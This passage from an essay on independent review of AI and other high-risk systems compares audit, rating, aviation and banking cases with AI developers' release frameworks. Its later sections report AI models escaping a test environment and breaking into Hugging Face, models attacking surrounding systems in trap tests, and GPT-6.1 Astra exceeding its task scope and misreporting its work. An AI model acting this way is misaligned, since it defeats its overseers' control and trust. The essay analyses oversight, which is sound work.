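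This is a good argument for using the director's knowledge, but not for letting her decide. If the board had her evidence, it would gain the same 0.57 and would also get the doubtful cases right. The agency can require her to write down what she knows, including the faults that worry her, and let the board question her engineers. Some expertise is hard to write down, and a board without technical members will miss part of it.

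### Who answers once someone else has signed?

Another worry is that a second signature lets everyone avoid blame. If the benefits system fails, the director can say the board cleared it, and the board can say it relied on her account. The Nimrod case supports this objection, since three organisations had a part in the safety case and none of them caught its errors.

Haddon-Cave recommended strengthening both roles. Along with the separate regulator, he proposed named duty holders, personally responsible for airworthiness, at the top of each service, in the operating command and in the unit. They were to receive letters stating that a senior officer who delegates this authority remains responsible for it. The MAA External Audit Panel later found the structure in place. The MAA audits the duty holders, who must produce plans to correct any problems it finds, so they remain answerable long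 after an aircraft has entered service.

The British arrangement is limited evidence for independent clearance, because the armed services kept the job of releasing aircraft to service while the MAA writes the rules and checks compliance. Toy (2014), then head of regulation and certification at the MAA, records that the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. One of the four it rejected would have given the regulator the job of releasing aircraft. The audit panel's findings cover whether the ministry carried out the reforms, not whether flying became safer.

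For the benefits system, the board should sign that the evidence meets the requirements, and the director should sign that she accepts the remaining risk, will watch for failures and will switch the system off if certain things happen. If the system then cuts off the wrong people for three months before anyone notices, she can't blame the board, because noticing was her job. Neither signature counts as the recipients' consent. *AI-GRACE* treats an organisation's own authorization as separate from any consent it needs from the people affected.

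### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

Reviewers often need something from the owner. Outside assessors want the next contract, and officials on an internal board may hope to work for the director one day. These incentives remain even if the board moves to another building.

The agency can reduce the dependence by having its head choose the assessors and pay them from a separate budget. It can also rotate them so that no firm relies on one director for most of its income, and bar board members from taking a job with the director for a year or two. These measures cost money and make good reviewers harder to recruit, especially in AI, where many people who understand the systems work for companies that sell them. Because some dependence will remain, the board has reason to publish the grounds for its decisions, so that outsiders can see when it has been too lenient.

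### Delay has victims

Every week the board spends reviewing a good system makes people wait another week for their benefits. Suppose a system has a useful life of three years and a review takes up three months of it. A system with a 0.5% chance of being unsafe is worth 0.9, and the delay reduces that value by about 0.075. Stopping one system with a 10% risk avoids a loss of 1. The review is therefore worth the delay if it stops at least one such system for about every 13 good ones it delays.

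The answer depends on the kind of system. A tool for sorting internal mail will rarely justify a three-month review, so the agency could let its owner clear it. New rules also take time to absorb. When the MAA published its regulations in 2011, duty holders faced what the audit panel called a "bow wave" of work.

A deadline protects owners from a board that avoids blame by never deciding. If missing the deadline clears a system automatically, an overworked board will clear systems it hasn't reviewed. A timid board can refuse systems without giving a reason if the default is refusal. It is better to send a late case to the head of the agency, who can ask why it is late and either allow more time or decide it.

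### Advice, veto and overruling on the record

How much independence matters also depends on the reviewer's powers. The board might only advise the director, it might have a veto, or the head of the agency might be able to overrule the board by signing a public statement of reasons.

If the director ignores the board's advice, her own limit of 21% applies. If the board has a veto, a system runs only when both approve it, so the board's stricter limit of 1% applies.

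Overruling on the record works by shifting blame to the person who overrules. Suppose the head of the agency starts with the same incentives as the director, but signing her name against the board's refusal would raise the share of the harm she bears from a fifth to three-fifths. Her line would then be 1/(1 + 0.6 × 19), or about 8%.

| The board's power | Highest risk at which a system runs | Main danger |
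|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 21% | The director ignores the advice |
| Veto | 1% | Useful systems never run |
| Refusal that the head can overrule on the record | 8% | Overruling becomes routine |

The 8% depends on an invented increase in blame, and it would be higher if nobody read the statement. An overruling should therefore expire, like any other exception, and someone outside the agency should receive a copy of the statement. Counting overrulings is also useful. If the head overrules the board every month, either the board is too strict or she is too lenient, and how those systems later perform will help to show which. The MAA's regulations similarly let duty holders in military aviation exceed the limits of an aircraft's release to meet specific operational needs.

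This arrangement suits the benefits system, where the harm is serious but the agency can restore payments and compensate people. It becomes less suitable as the possible harm grows, because an official can lose only so much. She may lose her job and her reputation over 1,000 wrongly stopped payments, but she can't lose much more over a disaster that kills thousands. Her share of the harm gets smaller as the harm gets larger, so she sets her pass line further above the right one. A veto is safer for systems that could cause harm on that scale, even though it will sometimes block a system that would have done no harm.

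## Does independence change what reviewers find?

The calculations in the previous section assume that people judge a system more leniently when they gain from clearing it. A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how large this bias can be. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI systems.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants.

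The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. They chose an auditor at random for each of the 233 and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

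Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the repeat readings were. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously similar. This is the share of smoke readings that fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

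| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat readings did not. Both would have clustered there if factories had spent only enough on filters to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most of them could just meet. Some auditors had probably taken no readings at all, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a textile plant would cost around 40,000.

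Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%. Assuming auditors never failed a clean reading by mistake, the share of passes that were genuine rose from about 66% under the old rules to about 92% under the new ones.

The improvement came from changes in how firms reported, not from hiring more honest firms. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, the new rules reduced the share of readings reported as within the limit by 18 percentage points, slightly more than the 15 points they found overall.

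Gujarat's old audit system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. A benefits agency might well choose similar protections for its AI assessors, such as the rotation suggested in the previous section. In Gujarat, these measures failed while factories chose and paid their own auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

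Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

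The dirtiest factories cleaned up most, probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish them severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. An AI assessor's honest report will likewise have little effect if the board clears the system anyway.

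### Which part of the reform worked?

The sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors by lot, paying them centrally, repeating their readings or rewarding accuracy. It also doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because even an auditor hired by the factory might have been more careful if she knew that someone would repeat a fifth of her readings.

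Reported pollution at factories under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although no group had the other reforms without the bonuses. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old rules reported more accurately after a surprise repeat visit to one of their factories.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat visits, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip the work. An agency that only picks its testing firm at random is therefore copying one part of the package,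 and nobody has tested that part alone.

Repeating a fraction of an assessor's tests can deter cheating. If an agency repeats a random fifth of them, an assessor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of those ten repeated (1 − 0.8^10). In Gujarat, the whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory, against an estimated $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative, and the estimate of harm from pollution is especially uncertain.

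How well this carries over to AI depends on what the assessor is measuring. If the testers report that the benefits system wrongly stopped none of 300 payments, a second team can rerun 60 of the same files and compare the results, much like taking a second reading at the same chimney. But if the question is whether a model would help someone build a weapon, two honest teams could write different tests and reach different answers, and the agency couldn't easily tell dishonesty from disagreement. Paying the first team to match the second team's results would then mostly reward it for copying the second team's methods.

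Gujarat also had more auditors willing to join the scheme than the researchers could use. An agency that can find only two firms able to test a language model gains much less from assigning them at random, because both firms know they will be reviewing again next year. Finally, the factories were already running, so the experiment tested inspections rather than permission to start, and did not measure what is lost by delaying a useful system.

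### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds it rated. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap as a natural experiment. It compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This increase lowered a typical issuer's borrowing costs by about a tenth of a percentage point,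 or $51,000 a year at the time.

Moody's rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change. The increase also appeared only for issuers with whom the conflict of interest was greater, because they probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but it doesn't by itself show that they became less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before.

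*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) makes that case using the same switch. A company that hires a rating agency may give it private information, such as plans and forecasts. The study found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits later. The two studies are compatible if the fee bought the issuer some leniency but being hired gave the agency better information. The better information may have had the larger effect.

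Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Better information alone doesn't explain these ratings, because if the agencies had learned that these companies were sound, the companies should have defaulted less often. The effect was larger among companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to pressure it. This was not an experiment, and companies that stay with an agency may differ in ways the study missed.

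Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. Egan-Jones is a rating agency paid by investors, some of whom must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would let such investors earn more without holding extra capital. Knowing who pays also isn't enough to tell which agency to trust. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) found that S&P, which is paid by issuers, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also paid by issuers, was less strict and no more accurate.

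One reason may be that agencies want to protect their reputations. According to Penn State's summary of a later study, Bonsall, Muller and colleagues argue that this leads issuer-paid agencies to act responsibly. Reputation probably restrains AI assessors less. Investors can eventually count how many highly rated bonds defaulted, but few people track whether the AI systems an assessor approved later caused harm.

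An AI developer can also give an assessor it hires access to its engineers, records of failed tests and versions of the model that the public can't use. An agency that pays the assessor instead can secure the same access by refusing to consider a system unless the developer provides it.

Agencies that can't find an outside reviewer may still benefit from having a separate internal team do the review. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one rating agency, both of which judged bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades.

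### A risk model written for the traders

In 2012 the JPMorgan Chase office that invested the bank's spare deposits lost at least $6.2 billion trading credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. Its London traders had taken such large positions that the affair became known as the "London Whale".

The bank limited the office's risk using value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that the office's losses should exceed on only about 5 trading days in 100. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that when the office went over its limit in January 2012, the bank temporarily raised its bank-wide limit, which the office had also broken, instead of telling the traders to sell. The bank was waiting for a new model that was expected to cut the office's measured risk by 44%.

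The head of the trading operation had asked Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, to design that model. Hagan had never designed a value-at-risk model and said he felt rushed. The bank's Model Review Group, which was part of the risk division, not the trading office, found mathematical and operational problems. It asked for plans and dates for fixing them, but nobody set the dates or completed the plans. The bank approved the model on 30 January anyway, and the office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

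Hagan's complaint about the old model was reasonable. Losses should have exceeded its estimate on about 5 days in 100, but they had never done so in the previous year. If each day's result were independent, the chance of this would be about three in a million. The old model had probably overstated the risk in that year's markets, but this doesn't show that half the old figure was right. The bank would normally have run the two models side by side for several months, but this time it did little testing, and nobody challenged the result.

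The traders were now under their limit and could take on more risk. The bank didn't follow a recommendation to lower the limit from $95 million to $70 million to suit the new model. In May the bank went back to the old model, under which the office would have been over its limit continuously since mid-January.

A more independent reviewer might not have prevented this. The Model Review Group was already outside the trading office and found real faults in the new model, but the bank still approved it. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received copies of emails about the model and asked no questions at the time. The bank was also failing to enforce other limits. By 17 April the traders had exceeded one by 1,074%, and the bank still hadn't made them reduce their positions.

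The case is better evidence against letting people design the measure used to restrain them. This applies to AI, where developers often have good reasons to replace an old test. Suppose the director's engineers write a new test for the benefits system, and its measured rate of wrongful stops falls from 1.4% to 0.7%. The new test may be better, but the system hasn't changed. The board should keep the old test in force, run both tests on the same version of the system and have someone outside her department explain the difference. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations similarly recommended investigating any new model that substantially lowers measured risk.

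### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers. Boeing employees, for example, check parts of a design against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA delegates this work largely because the manufacturer has more engineers and knows the aircraft better.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both planes had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

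The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

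Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months showed that the rules needed fixing. Pass-or-fail clearance has the same weakness, because a system can pass every test and still be unsafe if no requirement covers the dangerous fault.

The case supports keeping reviewers away from the owner's influence, but it is hard to say how much delegation contributed. The FAA was a separate public body with the power to refuse, yet it certified the aircraft and let it keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. FAA staff might have accepted Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond even if they had done all the checking themselves. Disaster inquiries also leave out the faults that company engineers catch, so they can't show whether delegation does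 more harm than good.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to make the employees who do this work less dependent on their bosses. It requires the FAA to approve each of these employees at makers of large airliners, and it introduced civil penalties for managers who interfere with them. The law's effect on safety will be hard to measure, because crashes caused by a new airliner's design were already rare.

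AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate. If they do, they should at least check for themselves the assumptions the rest of the safety case depends on. For the benefits system, the most important assumption may be that a caseworker will notice a wrong decision before the recipient misses a rent payment. The director's team can run most of the tests, but the board should have someone else measure how quickly caseworkers notice wrong decisions.

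### When outside reviewers add little

An assessor must find a fault and report it to warn the board. Independence mainly improves the reporting. In Gujarat, the instruments and methods were standard, so pollution was fairly easy to find, and most of the problem was inaccurate reporting. An assessor of an AI system may be honest and still not know what to look for.

Suppose the director's favourite testing firm finds 80% of serious faults but reports only half of those, so the board hears about 40% of them. An outside team with less experience and access might find 50% and report 95% of those, so the board would hear about 48%, only slightly more. If the agency instead chose and paid the skilled firm itself, and the firm then reported 95% of what it found, the board would hear about 76%. When experts are scarce, it may be better to change who employs the good ones than to replace them with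 less skilled independent reviewers.

The value of a second team also depends on which tests it runs. Suppose a standard test misses 40% of serious faults because its questions don't touch them. A second team that repeats the test can expose a false report, but it will miss the same faults. If it writes its own test, which also misses 40% but for unrelated reasons, the two tests together will miss only 16%. In practice they will miss more than that because their blind spots will overlap, especially if both teams read the same papers and rely on the developer's description of the system. Repeating some tests is still worthwhile as a check on honesty, but where test methods are unsettled, a second team should spend much of its time on its own tests.

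There is less evidence about delay. Studies of credit ratings have mixed results. Issuer-paid agencies became more timely at predicting defaults, but Egan-Jones, which charges investors, updates its ratings more often than its issuer-paid competitors. Neither result shows how long an independent review of an AI system will take or whether the wait will be worth it.

An agency could find out by recording how long each review takes and which faults the outside team finds that the director's staff did not report. This could take many reviews, because even 20 without a new fault are compatible with such faults in up to 14% of systems. A faster method is to plant known faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The agency could give both teams copies of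 the benefits system with ten planted faults, such as a rule that mishandles irregular earnings. If the outside team reports no more of them than the director's staff do, the agency is paying for independence without learning anything new about its systems.

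## What happened when AI developers tied releases to fixed lines?

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly clear their own products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework for doing so in September 2023. Eleven companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. These frameworks typically name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. They also set out what the company will do if a model has these abilities.

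Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have come close to a fixed line or crossed it. OpenAI kept its lines and held back work on two models in 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which it had never invoked.

### Four risk levels, then two thresholds

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in December 2023, staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several risk areas. The company could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, so the framework combined a graded risk score with a pass-or-fail line between medium and high. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI rules, notes that the framework also created a Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI wanted the group to bring together expertise from across the company and prepare its leaders and board for safety decisions.

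The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower risk levels, low and medium, on the grounds that they had played no part in how the company ran the process. That is plausible, since models at either level could be released. But outsiders could no longer see when a model moved from low to medium and so was getting closer to the line that would block its release.

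The other two levels became thresholds for what a model can do in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it opens up an unprecedented kind of route to such harm. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

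OpenAI can't release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model it rates Critical also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those development safeguards should be, so its rule was to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

Unlike the 2023 ratings, the new thresholds measure ability without taking safeguards into account. This makes it harder to lower a rating by promising good safeguards, but crossing a threshold no longer determines whether a model can be released. Someone must then judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has published no number for that. It does set a target for each safeguard, and its automated tests have preset levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. But the final judgements on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether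 its safeguards are sufficient are broad, so OpenAI's leaders have more discretion than a 1% limit gives the director of benefits.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The leadership is therefore both the accountable owner and the reviewing authority. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

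OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. It was still applying the April 2025 thresholds when it had its first Critical model.

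### Astra reaches the top threshold

In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a different model, Astra, then in development, had Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

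OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model reached the point where the Critical standard might apply. Astra reached that point before the revision, so the company had to define the standard while it was already developing the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Astra work now required the strictest security, and on 18 August staff had still not moved many Astra workloads to environments that met the new standard. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

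The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

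The evidence for the safeguards is harder to weigh. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI doesn't give a figure that Astra had to reach. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who tries five times has a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, and other safeguards must then catch the request. OpenAI also set traps to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran, since zero attempts in 50 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

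It is hard to tell how much the Critical threshold itself achieved. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which would probably have forced OpenAI to act even without a framework. The pause also covered only some of the training of OpenAI's most advanced models. The clearest effects of the possible Critical rating were the strict security for all Astra work and, from 7 August, extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI accepted these burdens before it had shown that Astra was Critical.

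On the other hand, OpenAI went from its first warning to approving the safeguards in 25 days. It had put a lot of work into them, so the speed doesn't prove it was lenient, but the same company wrote the standard, built the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" either for staying within the scope of its task and permissions or for how it told users about the work it had done.

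Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the reports don't name. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking and didn't always report its actions accurately. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference.

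Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Under a rule that let strengths offset weaknesses, that improvement might have made up for the overstepping, but OpenAI refused to release the model. A rule requiring a pass on every test would have led to the same decision, whether or not OpenAI had written one down.

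Neither fault matches any of the framework's thresholds, which concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Both could still count under the framework, because OpenAI can argue that a dangerous model is safe to release partly because it follows instructions and shows few signs of deception. A model that oversteps and misreports its work would weaken that argument. But Jain's statement doesn't name the tests or give the standard for passing, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the model failed or whether OpenAI set that standard before seeing the results.

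The decision is good evidence that a company can reject its own model, but weaker evidence that it would do so however much it stood to lose. A company that rejects an upgrade can try again with the next version, whereas one that stops developing its best models may lose its place in the market.

OpenAI has since begun to put more weight on decisions made before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models continues. Ideally this would be a safety case like those in aviation, although OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous. A release check would have come too late for the models that broke into Hugging Face, since they were still in testing. However, the safety case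 for the Nimrod aircraft missed the key dangers, so the usefulness of such a document depends on the people who check it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Each new level of model ability required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic had to pause if those safeguards weren't ready when a model reached that level.

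Anthropic's promise had an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund note that in the first version, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had also been adjusting the requirements themselves. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing but no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

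In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, for the first time. That month it also relaxed the standard, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said this was because the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from stolen models. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy there, later wrote that protection against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be right, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take the change on trust when it relaxed the requirement in the same month it had to meet it.

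On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the lines in its policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, although the policy required a similar document only for models over the line.

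Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and can still choose to pause. But stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models only in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same.

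Anthropic has replaced its old thresholds mainly with a non-binding public list of safety goals and with Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. In it, the company estimates the overall risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Unlike the old thresholds, a Risk Report can describe a serious danger without stopping anything, so Anthropic has in effect replaced a clearance gate with something closer to a graded assessment.

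### The grey zone and the cost of crossing a line

Anthropic officially argues that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts this and makes two further arguments about fixed lines.

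A company can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap a grey zone and expects models to stay in it for a long time.

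A promise to pause takes effect where the grey zone begins, but governments and competitors are unlikely to act until the grey zone ends. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. The original plan assumed a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade everyone else. He now thinks that assumption was a mistake. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

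His second argument is that a fixed line can put pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed it. The next thresholds in the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down nearly as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the line would therefore have greatly damaged the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards would be ready. He thinks this pressure distorted Anthropic's assessments, though he doesn't think the company made an unreasonable call.

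This pressure is more dangerous when the evidence could support either answer, because a biased assessor can then defend their conclusion, just as a careful one can. If a test clearly showed that a model could make a weapon, assessors would find it hard to say otherwise.

Karnofsky thinks fixed lines can be useful. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, work that required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The public commitment showed that this work mattered to the company's leaders. He thinks a line works best as a target when it is difficult but achievable, and that the later security requirements could not be met in time.

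### What the change gave up

Critics of the change suspect that AI companies will do the wrong thing when it matters most. If so, a promise is valuable because it is hard to escape, and a more flexible policy makes it easier for a company to talk itself into a release. Karnofsky accepts this argument up to a point. He replies that a rigid promise can also commit a company to the wrong action, and that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording but not its purpose.

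Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the new policy, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public criticism and perhaps action from regulators, and keeping it would have sent a credible warning. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic admits to high risk in a Risk Report but defends the release anyway.

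They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim it was adding little to the overall risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best of the three. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

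That comparison leaves out some intermediate options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability, and could also have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals. Neither step would have required it to stop while competitors continued.

They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. These frameworks influence each other, and OpenAI acknowledges that two of the reports in its framework parallel Anthropic's. But six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, so at least one large competitor hadn't treated the change as permission to ignore its own lines.

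Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's delay lasted only weeks and was partly due to the break-in, so he could fairly say his prediction still stands. But OpenAI did take burdensome precautions based on a finding of "cannot rule out", the kind of evidence that puts a model in the grey zone.

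### Did the pressure come from the gate or from the judge?

Suppose staff at a company think there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous line. Declaring a crossing that hasn't happened would cause a loss F, and missing one that has would cause a loss M. By the same reasoning that gave the pass line B/(B + H), they should declare a crossing when its probability is above F/(F + M).

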